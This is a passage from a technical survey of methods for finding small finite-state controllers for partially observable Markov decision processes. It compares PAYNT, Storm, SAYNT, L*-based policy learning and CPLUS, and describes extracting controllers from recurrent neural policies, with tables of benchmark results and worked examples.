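| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | at least 0.946 | found in 9 minutes, 8% searched after 30 minutes |

Three nodes are necessary, and the fourth has so far added only 0.003. Andriushchenko and colleagues described the four-node controller in words. It heads for one of the top corners, which it can recognise, then walks back and forth along the top row to collect coins before turning to the goal. Its moves sometimes fail, and it uses these failures to stay near the coins long enough.

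In 2022, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared PAYNT with Storm, which explores beliefs. The table shows each program's best result and the time it took. For Hallway and Rocks, lower values are better.

| Problem | States | Storm | PAYNT | PAYNT's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 17 | 0.85 (32 min) | 0.92 (15 min) | 10 nodes added |
| Hallway | 61 | 19.2 (under 1 s) | 14.9 (3 min) | 3 nodes |
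| Refuel | 208 | 0.67 (under 1 s) | 0.67 (3 min) | 2 nodes |
| Drone | 1,226 | 0.92 (32 min) | 0.97 (10 min) | 2 nodes added |
| Rocks | 6,553 | 20 (4 min) | 42 (3 s) | 1 node |

PAYNT did well on problems with a moderate number of actions and observations. On Rocks, which has 1,645 observations, the best controller PAYNT found was a poor memoryless one. On Hallway, PAYNT also compared well with an earlier search method by Akshat Kumar and Shlomo Zilberstein, which needed 15 nodes and almost an hour to reach 15.1 steps. This comparison is only approximate because the two versions of the problem differ slightly.

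The 2025 paper also tests PAYNT on problems with a limit on costs, where randomised controllers should in principle have an advantage. On one of them, a deterministic controller with two nodes achieved a reward of 31.6, while randomised controllers from two other methods, with five and ten nodes, achieved 23.2 and 16.9. This is probably because both of those methods search locally and can stop at a poor controller. Randomisation itself can't explain the lower rewards, because every deterministic controller is a special case of a randomised one of the same type and size.

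Small controllers can also be good when two agents have to cooperate without communicating. In a box-pushing task, PAYNT found a pair of controllers with two nodes each and a value of 224.7. Another method, InfJESP, reached 219.2 with 85 and 89 nodes, though its nodes work more like those of a Moore machine, which inflates the count. InfJESP did better in a two-agent version of Tiger, reaching 8.22 with 43 and 48 nodes, while PAYNT's best pair after half an hour had three nodes each and a value of −2.28. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that PAYNT struggles when a task needs a lot of memory. This limitation matters for later comparisons because PAYNT is often the baseline for controllers learned from existing policies.

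A designer who doesn't need a proof of optimality can save a lot of time. For a power manager with two queues and 43 million possible designs, PAYNT took about six and a half hours to find the best design and rule out the rest, but seven minutes to find one within 0.2 per cent of the best.

### Combining the search with beliefs

Belief exploration and controller search tend to fail on different problems. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two tiny examples. In one, the best policy repeats the same action and takes four steps on average. PAYNT finds it in under a second. Storm can't explore the infinitely many beliefs, so it stops after 1,000 and assumes random actions from there on. Its policy takes about 4.1 steps.

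The other example has only nine beliefs and is trivial for Storm. The best controller has three nodes, and PAYNT has to search a family of about 20 billion controllers. It calls the model checker 545 times. It finds the best controller after 105 calls and uses the remaining 440 to prove that no better one exists.

SAYNT combines the two programs and lets each use the other's results. When Storm stops exploring at a belief b, it needs an estimate of what the agent can still achieve from there. SAYNT takes this from PAYNT's latest controller, using the node that suits the belief best:

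estimate for b = max over n: Σₛ b(s) · V(s, n)

Here V(s, n) is the controller's value from state s and node n. If the aim is to minimize this value, SAYNT takes the minimum. The better the controller, the fewer beliefs Storm has to explore.

In the other direction, PAYNT uses Storm's policy to choose where to search first. If Storm's policy never uses some action on a given observation, PAYNT first searches only controllers that don't use it there either. If the policy uses three different actions on the same observation, a deterministic controller needs three nodes to do the same, so PAYNT can add that memory at once. In the nine-belief example, this reduced calls to the model checker by a factor of ten.

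By default, SAYNT alternates between 60 seconds of controller search and 10 seconds of belief exploration. It outputs two controllers, a small one from PAYNT and one from Storm that is usually much larger. The table compares them with the controllers each program found alone within 15 minutes. The numbers in brackets are controller sizes in stored table entries rather than nodes. Lower values are better for Lanes+ and Hallway.

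| Problem | PAYNT alone | Storm alone | SAYNT, from beliefs | SAYNT, from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+ | 8,223 (42) | 18,870 (8,100) | 4,805 (8,100) | 6,591 (34) |
| Hallway | 15.54 (66) | 12.55 (1,900) | 12.55 (1,800) | 15.46 (86) |
| Refuel-20 | 0.02 (348) | 0.15 (1,200) | 0.24 (1,500) | 0.20 (360) |
| Drone-8-2 | 0.90 (6,400) | 0.68 (280,000) | 0.96 (140,000) | 0.90 (6,400) |
| Tiger | 7.93 (34) | 50.38 (58) | 50.38 (58) | 31.61 (48) |

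SAYNT's gain over the better of the two programs ranged from almost nothing to more than 40 per cent. It was largest on Refuel-20 and on Lanes+, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had designed to be hard for both programs. On Hallway, Storm alone did much better than in the 2022 comparison, and SAYNT could not improve on Storm's result.

Even a single exchange of results can save time. On a smaller drone problem, Storm alone took 56 seconds to reach a success probability of 0.95. When it started from a controller that PAYNT had found in nine seconds, it reached 0.97 one second later. On a small grid problem, PAYNT alone reached a value of 0.94 in 258 seconds, but after one second of belief exploration it reached 2.03 in 38 seconds. SAYNT used only a quarter to a third as much memory as Storm, which quickly filled all 64 gigabytes on some problems.

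SAYNT is not always the best choice. On Rocks, Storm found an equally good controller in 15 seconds, while SAYNT took about four minutes. In a preliminary comparison on tasks with common discount factors, the point-based solver SARSOP beat SAYNT on most problems. According to RWTH Aachen's *Paper in FMSD Journal*, a journal version of the SAYNT paper integrates the two programs more tightly and includes more extensive experiments.

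Controllers built from beliefs are usually harder to read. Storm creates a node for every belief it explores, then adds PAYNT's nodes, which take over where the exploration stopped. The result is typically 10 to 100 times larger than the controller found by the search. Each of Storm's nodes has a definite meaning, for example that the agent is in one state with probability 7/8 and in another with probability 1/8. But two nodes may stand for almost the same belief and lead to the same behaviour, and a reader would have to work through both.

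The larger controller is often only slightly better. On the Query problem, the controller that Storm built from beliefs had 7,700 entries and a value of 511.3, while the one PAYNT found by search had 26 entries and a value of 509.5. Tiger is an exception, since the smaller controller saves only 10 entries and loses more than a third of the value. On Rocks, Storm's controller is the smaller one, with 115 entries compared with about 3,300 for PAYNT's. PAYNT stores an action and a next node for each of the 1,645 observations, including any the agent never receives, while Storm's controller covers only the situations the agent can reach.

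SAYNT now also serves as a baseline for the controllers that Hudák and colleagues extract from neural networks.

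## Can a controller be learned from a policy that already exists?

When a task needs too many nodes for PAYNT, solvers that explore beliefs or sample possible futures can often still find a good policy, but rarely one that a person can read. One way to get a readable version is to learn a controller that imitates the solver's policy. The learning program only needs to be able to look up which action the policy takes after a given history. The controller can be hundreds of times smaller than the original policy. It can also perform better or much worse, because the original often has gaps that the program has to fill.

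### The L* algorithm

The standard method, L*, comes from Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). Angluin designed it for automata that accept or reject words, and a later version by Shahbaz and Groz learns Mealy machines, which is the form needed for controllers. The program uses two kinds of query:

- An output query takes a sequence of observations and returns the action that the policy chooses after the last one.
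- An equivalence query takes a candidate controller. It returns either a confirmation that the candidate matches the policy or a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the two choose different actions.

The program keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a history, and each column for a sequence of observations that might follow it. Each entry is the action the policy takes at the end of the combined sequence. If two rows differ in any column, the policy acts differently after the same later observations, so the two histories can't share a node.

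For example, a caregiver might feed the baby when it cries but ignore the next two sounds after each feed. The table starts with one row, for the empty history, and one column for each observation. This row has "feed" for crying and "ignore" for quiet. The program then extends the history by one observation to find where each link leads. After "quiet" the row is the same, so that link returns to the first node. After "cry" the row is "ignore, ignore", which is new, so this history becomes a second node.

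The program then extends the new history, "cry". Both "cry, cry" and "cry, quiet" give "ignore, ignore", the same as "cry". Every extended history now matches an existing node, so the table is closed and the program can build a candidate controller from it. This candidate feeds the baby once and then ignores it forever, because every link from the second node leads back to that node.

An equivalence query might return four cries in a row as a counterexample, because the policy feeds after the fourth cry and the candidate doesn't. The candidate wrongly puts "cry" and "cry, cry" in the same node. If they belonged together, replacing the first two cries with one would not change the last action, but the policy feeds after four cries and ignores the third. The remaining two cries therefore distinguish the two histories, and the program adds them as a new column.

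| History | Then cry | Then quiet | Then cry, cry | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | feed | ignore | ignore | 1 |
| cry | ignore | ignore | ignore | 2 |
| cry, cry | ignore | ignore | feed | 3 |
| quiet | feed | ignore | ignore | same as 1 |
| cry, quiet | ignore | ignore | feed | same as 3 |
| cry, cry, cry | feed | ignore | ignore | same as 1 |
| cry, cry, quiet | feed | ignore | ignore | same as 1 |

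The third row no longer matches the second, so it becomes a third node. The table is closed again, and this time the candidate is correct.

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire devised this way of analysing counterexamples. A binary search can find the right place to cut the counterexample, so even a very long one takes only a few extra queries (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026, *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*).

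L* never creates more nodes than necessary, because any controller that reproduces the policy must assign histories with different rows to different nodes. Each counterexample adds at least one node, so if the policy needs n nodes, L* finds them after at most n − 1 counterexamples. If no finite controller can reproduce the policy, the table may keep growing forever.

### Copying a policy from Storm

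Bork and colleagues applied L* to policies from the model checker Storm, which assign an action to each belief that Storm has explored. To answer an output query, the program finds the belief that the observations lead to and looks up its action. To answer an equivalence query, it takes one history for each belief and compares the policy's action with the candidate controller's.

Some output queries have no answer, for two reasons. First, many observation sequences can never occur. The robot in the four-cell grid, for example, receives its special initial observation only once, so it doesn't matter what a controller would do if that observation came again. Bork and colleagues mark such entries "don't care". Second, some sequences can occur, but Storm stopped exploring before it reached them. These entries are "don't know", and the controller will need an action for them.

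During learning, L* treats "don't care" as another action, so it may separate two histories only because one row has "don't care" where the other has "feed". After learning, the program merges nodes whose entries don't conflict. Choosing the merges is not straightforward, because a row with "feed, don't care" is compatible with both "feed, feed" and "feed, ignore", which conflict with each other.

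Bork and colleagues say that their method produces the smallest possible controller for the given policy. To do this, the program must find the best combination of merges, and problems of this kind are hard. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, note that it is NP-hard to decide whether an automaton with k states fits when some words may be either accepted or rejected. Their algorithm guarantees the smallest automaton. It uses a constraint solver to check whether any automaton with n states fits all the answers so far, and increases n only if none does. It solved almost all the problems in a standard collection within 200 seconds each, while an earlier method based on L* solved only about half. It learns automata that only accept or reject, so it would have to be extended to more than two actions before it could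 learn most controllers.

For the "don't know" entries, Bork and colleagues compare three options:

- The exact copy keeps Storm's own fallback, a simple policy computed in advance that takes over where the exploration stopped.
- The randomised completion copies what the controller does elsewhere. If three nodes feed on crying and one ignores it, a missing entry for crying becomes "feed with probability ¾, ignore with probability ¼".
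- The deterministic completion turns every "don't know" into "don't care" and merges nodes again. This gives the smallest controllers and adds no randomness.

Stan and colleagues handle missing answers differently, leaving those table entries open and having a satisfiability solver choose values that make the table a valid automaton. Their program doesn't look for the smallest automaton because they developed it to verify systems with any number of components, where any automaton that proves safety is enough.

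### Smaller, and sometimes better

More than 80 per cent of the controllers that Bork and colleagues learned had fewer than ten nodes, and more than half had fewer than four. The table gives the value for each problem, with the size in brackets. Size is the number of nodes, except for Storm, where it is the number of states in the Markov chain that its policy induces on beliefs. "Time-out" means that PAYNT did not finish within an hour.

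| Problem | Better if | Storm | Exact copy | Randomised completion | Deterministic completion | PAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuel-20 | higher | 0.14 (46) | 0.14 (4) | 0.23 (4) | 0.23 (3) | time-out |
| hallway2 | higher | 0.05 (4,517) | 0.05 (16) | 0.16 (17) | 0.06 (12) | time-out |
| grid-avoid-4-01 | higher | 0.75 (10) | 0.75 (5) | 0.90 (6) | 0.67 (3) | 0.93 (5) |
| 4x5x2-95 | higher | 1.29 (26) | 1.29 (18) | 1.28 (18) | 1.26 (16) | 2.02 (4) |
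| network | higher | 160 (19) | 160 (5) | 158 (6) | 77 (4) | 280 (3) |
| maze-alex | lower | 8.77 (29) | 8.77 (16) | 22.2 (16) | 7.09 (8) | 7.09 (3) |
| problem-storm-extended | lower | 3,009 (64) | 3,009 (61) | 98 (62) | 98 (1) | 98 (1) |
| rocks-12 | lower | 38 (9) | 38 (2) | 38 (2) | infinite (1) | time-out |

The largest reduction was on hallway2, from 4,517 states to 12 nodes. The value was poor to begin with and barely changed. The randomised completion had five more nodes and more than twice the value.

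A simplified policy can be better than the original because Storm's policy is weakest where the crude fallback takes over. The completions discard the fallback and reuse behaviour from the part that Storm optimised. If a late history ends up in the same node as an early one, the agent continues with what worked before. On problem-storm-extended, which the designers of the test set made difficult for Storm, this replaced a 64-state policy with a single node and cut the cost from 3,009 to 98.

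This works only if the best behaviour is regular enough to keep following the same pattern, which Bork and colleagues expect of most practical problems. But the merging step only checks that the entries don't conflict. It doesn't use the POMDP, so it can merge histories that need different actions. On network, the deterministic completion lost more than half the value. On rocks-12, it merged two nodes, and the resulting controller may never finish the task, which makes its expected cost infinite.

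Neither completion is reliably better. The randomised completion did much better on grid-avoid-4-01 and much worse on maze-alex. Since learning usually takes less than a second, Bork and colleagues suggest trying all three options and keeping the best.

If the exact copy is among the candidates, the result should never be worse than Storm's policy. The one exception was a version of Tiger, where Storm's policy had a value of 50.38 and all three learned controllers had 20.41. Bork and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possible cause is that the equivalence query tests only one history for each belief, so it can miss a mistake on another history that leads to the same belief.

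L* can remove redundancy in how a policy is written down, but it can't simplify needlessly complex behaviour. In a four-by-four grid where the robot doesn't know its position and has to avoid a hole, Storm's policy moves right three times and then down for ever. An exact copy needs five nodes to count the moves. PAYNT found a three-node controller that moves right once and then alternates between right and down, and it succeeds more often (0.93 compared with 0.80).

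The same limitation explains the result on 4x5x2-95, where PAYNT's 4-node controller earns 2.02 and the 16-node controller from the deterministic completion earns 1.26. The learned controllers are no better than the policy they came from. However, PAYNT took 47 minutes, while Storm and L* together took less than a second. Letting Storm explore for longer would give L* a better policy to start from.

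Speed is the main advantage of learning over searching. Bork and colleagues obtained controllers for seven problems on which PAYNT ran out of time, and six of these controllers were the smallest yet reported. On two other problems, a drone task and a version of Lanes, Storm's policies had about 3,200 and 2,700 states, and L* could not finish within an hour. PAYNT found single-node controllers for both, with better values than Storm's policies.

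### Checking candidates instead of copying

A designer often does not need an exact copy of a policy. If a robot must stay safe with a probability above 0.7, any controller that achieves this will do, whether or not it matches the policy it was learned from. Chakraborty and colleagues build on this idea in CPLUS (Counterexample-guided Policy Learning Using Sampling), which keeps the table of L* but changes how both kinds of query work.

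The output queries go to DESPOT, an online planner that chooses an action by sampling possible futures from the current history. CPLUS calls DESPOT only for histories needed to fill the table, so it doesn't require a complete policy in advance. It also stores each answer, because sampling might produce a different action if the same history were queried again.

A model checker replaces the equivalence query. It computes the probability that the candidate controller stays safe, and if this is above the threshold α, CPLUS returns the controller. Otherwise, the model checker produces a set of paths on which the candidate has an accident. Their probabilities add up to at least 1 − α, so they show that the candidate fails.

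CPLUS then searches these paths for a history after which the planner would have acted differently. If the planner's policy meets the threshold, such a history must exist, because a policy that made the same choices on every path would have the same accidents with the same probabilities and miss the threshold too. The disagreement adds a new column to the table, as the fourth cry did in the baby example. If CPLUS finds no disagreement, it reports failure.

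Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a grid four cells wide and three high. The robot starts at the left end of the middle row and must avoid certain cells and stay inside the grid. It sees only the colour of its current cell, and the cells along its way to the right are all the same colour. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The threshold is 0.7.

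1. The planner's first action is to go right, and the first candidate always goes right.
2. The model checker rejects it. Four successful moves take the robot out of the grid, which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the threshold allows accidents with a probability of less than 0.3.
3. On this path, the planner would have gone up at the fourth step. CPLUS adds a column for three further observations. From the start, the planner's actions are "right, right, right", and after one observation they are "right, right, up". The two histories therefore need different nodes.
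4. Closing the table produces a controller with four nodes. The first three go right, and the fourth goes up from the grey cell at the right end of the row and down from the blue cell above it, for ever.
5. The model checker accepts this controller, which stays safe with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

The first three nodes count attempted moves, not cells. If a move fails, the robot can't detect it and turns upwards too early. The controller meets a threshold of 0.7, but CPLUS does not check whether a better one exists.

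Any controller that CPLUS returns is correct, because it has passed the model checker. Whether CPLUS returns one depends on the planner. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if a finite controller can reproduce the planner's policy, and that policy beats the threshold by some margin, CPLUS will stop with a correct controller. This relative completeness theorem gives no guarantee if no finite controller can reproduce the planner's policy.

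The margin is necessary because DESPOT maximises discounted reward, not safety. Chakraborty and colleagues set the reward to −1 for an accident and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the expected total reward would equal minus the probability of an accident, and a discount factor close enough to 1 approximates this as closely as desired. They used DESPOT's default of 0.95, which gives an accident 50 steps away only about 8 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The planner may therefore give too little weight to distant dangers. This can make CPLUS fail, but can't make it accept an unsafe controller.

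### How well CPLUS works

Each program had ten minutes in the experiments. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a version of CPLUS that takes its actions from a policy computed by Storm and uses DESPOT only for beliefs that Storm hasn't explored. The table shows the number of nodes and the time. In the card problems, a small deck is missing one card or has one duplicate. The agent draws cards at random and has to name the missing or duplicated card within a fixed number of steps.

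| Problem | Threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm | PAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 16 states | 0.99 | 25 (78 s) | 24 (49 s) | 5 (1.4 s) |
| Right 50 times, then down | 0.99 | 53 (139 s) | 53 (23 s) | none |
| 4 cards, one missing | 0.5 | 48 (12 s) | 29 (7 s) | 2 (0.2 s) |
| 5 cards, one missing | 0.5 | 118 (45 s) | 47 (16 s) | none |
| 4 cards, one duplicated | 0.5 | 356 (225 s) | 108 (184 s) | none |
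| 5 cards, one duplicated | 0.5 | none | none | none |
| Refuel | 0.5 | 3 (5 s) | 3 (1.5 s) | 1 (0.1 s) |

PAYNT was faster and found smaller controllers whenever a few nodes were enough, but CPLUS could handle tasks that need many nodes. The clearest example is a robot that has to go right 50 times and then down. Its controller must count the steps, and CPLUS found one with 53 nodes after testing only two candidates. The number of nodes is a poor measure of how hard this policy is to understand, since a short sentence describes it completely.

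The controllers from CPLUS can be far larger than necessary. With four cards and one missing, PAYNT met the threshold with two nodes, while CPLUS used 48 with DESPOT and 29 with Storm. A likely reason is that a sampling planner often chooses almost arbitrarily between actions that are about equally good, and L* adds nodes to reproduce these choices. Results from a version of the card game without a fixed deadline also suggest this. With five cards and one missing, CPLUS needed 337 nodes and nine minutes with DESPOT, but 31 nodes and eight seconds with Storm. A designer who wants a readable controller is therefore better off starting from a policy that behaves consistently, even if a less consistent one performs equally well.

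CPLUS did worst on random grids in which a tenth of the cells were dangerous and the robot could not tell the safe cells apart. With a threshold of 0.5 and five grids of each size, it succeeded on all of the 5-by-5 grids, two of the 10-by-10, one of the 15-by-15 and none of the 20-by-20. PAYNT solved 19 of the 20 grids with a single-node controller, in about a hundredth of a second or less. Storm on its own explored millions of beliefs but could not guarantee any safety, because it had no safe policy for the beliefs where it stopped exploring.

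CPLUS also has trouble with goals that have no deadline. An accident happens on a finite path, which is easy to use as a counterexample, but a robot that never reaches its goal may wander forever. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore set a deadline, such as 100 steps for the hallways. A controller that reaches the goal by the deadline with the required probability also meets the original requirement, which has no deadline.

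A large number of observations is a problem for every method based on L*. According to *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration* (2025), the number of output queries for a Moore machine grows with the number of inputs and the square of the number of nodes. The tables for Mealy machines also start with one column per observation. Rocks-12 has 1,645 observations, so each new node adds 1,645 rows with at least 1,645 entries each. This adds up to at least 2.7 million entries per node, although most are "don't care".

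As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest symbolic automata, in which one link can cover a whole set of observations, such as every battery level below 20 per cent. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns such automata with the fewest states. Koenders and Moerman (2024), in *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines*, instead split the output and learn several smaller machines that together reproduce the original. For a vehicle, one machine could control the steering and another the brakes, and a person could read each separately.

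## Can a neural policy be turned into a controller?

L* could query a neural network, but it looks for an exact copy of the policy, and a network whose memory is a vector of real numbers may have no finite exact copy. Researchers who start from recurrent networks therefore usually accept a controller that behaves approximately like the network. They start from networks because reinforcement learning, which improves a network by trial and error in simulated runs, can find good policies for POMDPs with hundreds of thousands of states, where SAYNT makes little progress. Once they have extracted a controller, they can compute its value exactly.

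### Why a finite machine can come close

Strictly speaking, a network running on a computer is already a finite-state machine. If its memory has 32 entries of 32 bits each, it has 2^1,024 possible memory states. The useful question is whether a controller with a handful of nodes can do nearly the same job.

Suppose a network with a single memory entry has learned to feed a crying baby unless it has just done so. The entry lies between 0.8 and 0.95 after a feed, depending on what happened before, and between −0.9 and −0.7 at all other times. The entry can take infinitely many values, but the network behaves in only two ways, so one node can replace all the high values and another all the low ones.

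The controller matches the network exactly if all the vectors in a group lead to the same action and, after each observation, to the same next group. In practice, some vectors usually don't. The errors can build up because the controller starts each step from the rounded memory of the step before. A network that counts cries without limit has no exact finite version, since every count needs its own group.

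*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) suggests that many networks use their continuous memory to track a few discrete concepts. Hudák and colleagues write that many difficult POMDPs have small controllers that are close to optimal. In that case, a controller can leave out much of the detail in the network's memory and still perform well.

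### Rounding the memory

The method of Koul and colleagues, quantised bottleneck insertion, has five steps:

1. Train a recurrent network, run it, and record its memory vectors and the features it extracts from each image.
2. Train an autoencoder on the memory vectors. This is a network that compresses a vector into a short code and then reconstructs the vector from the code. Every entry of the code has to be −1, 0 or 1. A second autoencoder does the same for the image features.
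3. Insert both autoencoders into the original network, so that its memory and features pass through the codes at every step. If the score drops, train the combined network to reproduce the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the combined network and record its steps. Each memory code becomes a node of a Moore machine, each feature code becomes an observation, and the recorded steps supply the links.
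5. Merge nodes until the machine is as small as possible.

Rounding makes training difficult because a small change in a number usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Koul and colleagues calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. This works in practice, although the gradient is biased.

The method was first tested on tasks for which the smallest machine was known. In one group, the agent had to work out which of four modes the environment was in, and the method found the smallest machine in 11 of 12 tests. In the remaining test, the network with rounded memory was only 98 per cent accurate, and the extracted machine had 50 nodes instead of 10. Another network had to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. With codes of 16 entries, the method found the correct four-node machine, but with 8 entries it produced 115 nodes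 and was right only 96 per cent of the time. A large machine can therefore be a sign of poor rounding, even if the task is simple.

The main tests were on six Atari games. The table gives the range over four code sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Nodes before merging | Nodes after merging | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 |
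| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,040–1,430 |

A code of 64 entries has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the networks used at most a few thousand. In four games the machine played as well as the network, or almost. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the machine never did. The autoencoders had reconstructed this rare situation badly, and the machine lost almost half of the score as a result.

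Some of the small machines seemed easy to interpret. In Pong, each observation led to the same node regardless of the previous node, so the policy apparently needed no memory. The machine had three nodes only because a Moore machine needs one for each action. In Bowling and Freeway, the machine had a single observation, so its actions did not depend on the screen. The Freeway policy moved up at every step.

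However, the graph leaves out part of the policy. An observation in the Pong machine is a code that a neural network computes from an image, and Koul and colleagues had not yet worked out what the codes meant.

### What merging hides

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) found that the smallest machines were hard to learn from. Merging nodes preserves a machine's behavior but can combine nodes that mean different things. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, one node covered screens from the start, middle and end of the game.

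They therefore went back to the large machines and simplified only the drawing. They replaced each long chain of nodes without branches with a single arrow, and merged parallel arrows between the same two nodes. This left the decision points, the nodes where the next step depends on the observation. They then removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each removal if the score fell by no more than a set tolerance.

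The table gives the number of nodes, with the number of decision points in brackets.

| Task | Extracted machine | After removing branches | After merging instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,274 (0) | 1,274 (0) | 19 (19) |
| Pong | 384 (2) | 271 (0) | 4 (4) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 (43) | 612 (0) | 21 (21) |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 (102) | 1,314 (0) | 30 (30) |
| CartPole | 7 (6) | 4 (2) | 3 (2) |
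| Lunar Lander | 1,426 (195) | 1,387 (184) | 41 (41) |

In all seven Atari games tested, every decision point could be removed without lowering the score, so the policies could play a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen. In Pong, the network chose between loops based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but the choice did not affect the result.

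This finding seems to contradict the earlier one that the Pong policy reacts to the screen and needs no memory. Both can fit because the games were deterministic, so the same moves always produced the same screens. Before merging, one of Koul and colleagues' Pong machines had 380 nodes and 374 observations, almost one observation per node. If nearly every screen is unique, a policy can choose its moves by the screen or by the time step, and the recorded runs don't show which it uses.

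Merging makes this worse because most nodes have links for only the few observations that followed them. The missing links are like the "don't care" entries in Bork and colleagues' tables, so the program can merge unrelated nodes. The Boxing policy was a straight line of 1,274 nodes that never used the screen. After merging, it had 19 nodes, and each seemed to decide based on the screen.

The method gave a sensible explanation of the policy on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart from a random starting position. The policy pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. The method was much less helpful on Lunar Lander, where 184 decision points remained. In versions of the Atari games with random events, different runs shared few nodes, and the machines were too large to analyse easily.

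### Checking the controller and training again

These game-playing machines could only be tested by playing the game, so they came without guarantees. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, applied the rounding method to POMDPs with a known model and a finite set of observations. Because the observations were already finite, they only had to round the memory, and a model checker could use the known model to compute exactly how well the controller performed.

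If a controller fails its specification, either it has too few nodes or the network hasn't learned enough. To tell which, the method looks at the pairs of node and state where the failure arises and measures how random the controller's choices are there, using the entropy

H = −Σₐ γ(a | n, z) · log γ(a | n, z)

The base of the logarithm is the number of actions, so H ranges from 0, when the choice is certain, to 1, when all actions are equally likely. If the average H is high, the network probably hasn't learned which action to take, so the method trains it further on runs that start from the critical states, with correct actions supplied by a policy that can see the state. If the average is low, the network strongly favors one action but the controller still fails, so the method allows the controller more nodes.

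In their example, an agent gets the same observation, blue, in three states and has to reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability ⅓. Its choices are certain, so H is 0 and the method adds a node. The two-node controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

In the largest test, with 160,000 states, the extracted controller had nine nodes and avoided obstacles on the way to its target with probability 0.98. The run took more than two hours, but PRISM-POMDP, an existing solver that computes near-optimal policies, ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. On a maze with 38 states, a five-node controller took 23 steps on average, while an earlier method with a hand-designed memory structure used 11 nodes and took 100 steps.

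Carr and colleagues say their controllers are within 2 per cent of the optimum. That holds for some of the smallest problems, but on a maze with 23 states their controller took 13.29 steps, 10 per cent more than the 12.04 taken by another solver's policy.

Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, use a similar loop for models whose probabilities are known only within a range. In an aircraft problem, for example, the probability that the pilot responds lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Their method works as follows:

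1. Pick one POMDP within the ranges and compute an approximate policy for it.
2. Train a recurrent network to imitate that policy in simulated runs.
3. Sort the network's memory vectors into a small number of clusters, which become the nodes. Feed each node and observation through the network to find the action probabilities and the next node.
4. Compute the controller's worst-case cost over all the ranges. Find probabilities that are especially bad for this controller, and go back to step 1 with them.

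The loop may never reach the best controller, but the computed cost is always an upper limit on the true worst-case cost. The true worst case may be slightly better because the calculation allows the probabilities to change with the controller's node, much like the node-dependent sensor errors of Kraske and colleagues.

The table compares the median over 20 runs with sequential convex programming, which optimises a controller of fixed size directly. Lower costs are better.

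| Problem | Direct, 3 nodes | Direct, 9 nodes | Extracted, up to 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 116.03 | 116.58 | 103.91 |
| Avoid | 20.07 | 29.51 | 18.29 |
| Evade | 37.97 | 39.78 | 37.95 |
| Intercept | 31.57 | 101.12 | 47.82 |

The direct method did worse with more nodes, probably because a larger search has more local optima to get stuck in. The extracted controllers were not sensitive to the node limit in this way. They did clearly worse only on Intercept, where the agent needs to gather information. The network imitates a policy that assumes the agent will see the state after one step, which gives the agent no reason to look for information. Galesloot and colleagues think this may explain the result. They also note that how best to extract a finite machine from a recurrent network is still an open problem.

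### Lexpop: training without a teacher

Lexpop, the method of Hudák and colleagues, trains its network by reinforcement learning instead of relying on an approximate teacher. It uses the POMDP model only to run simulations and to evaluate the final controller.

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that limits how much the policy can change in each update. Training runs 256 simulations in parallel. To make learning easier, the network gets extra rewards for reaching its goal, and later rewards count slightly less. The final evaluation uses the original objective, so these changes can't inflate the reported value.

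Once the network is trained, Lexpop records about a million steps of its behaviour and extracts a controller in one of two ways. Both treat the network as a black box.

The first is Alergia, a 1994 algorithm for learning probabilistic automata. It arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs share a path until they differ. It then merges nodes if a statistical test finds no difference in what the network did afterwards. Suppose the network went left in 70 of 100 cases after one history and in 65 of 100 after another. The difference could easily be chance, so Alergia can merge the two nodes if their later behaviour also looks alike. If the second figure were 20, Alergia would keep them separate. With enough data, Alergia finds the right controller if a finite controller can reproduce the network's behaviour exactly. The designer can't easily control how many nodes the resulting controller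 has.

The second way is to train another network to predict the recorded actions, with a memory that has exactly one entry for each node. The entries say how strongly the network is in each node, and in the finished controller one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. To choose the next node during training, the network uses a Gumbel-softmax layer:

y = softmax((p + g) ÷ τ)

Here p contains the logarithm of each node's probability (up to a constant), g is random noise from a particular distribution, and τ is an adjustable temperature. Picking the node with the largest p + g would select each node with exactly the right probability but give almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax function instead produces a smooth mixture of the nodes.

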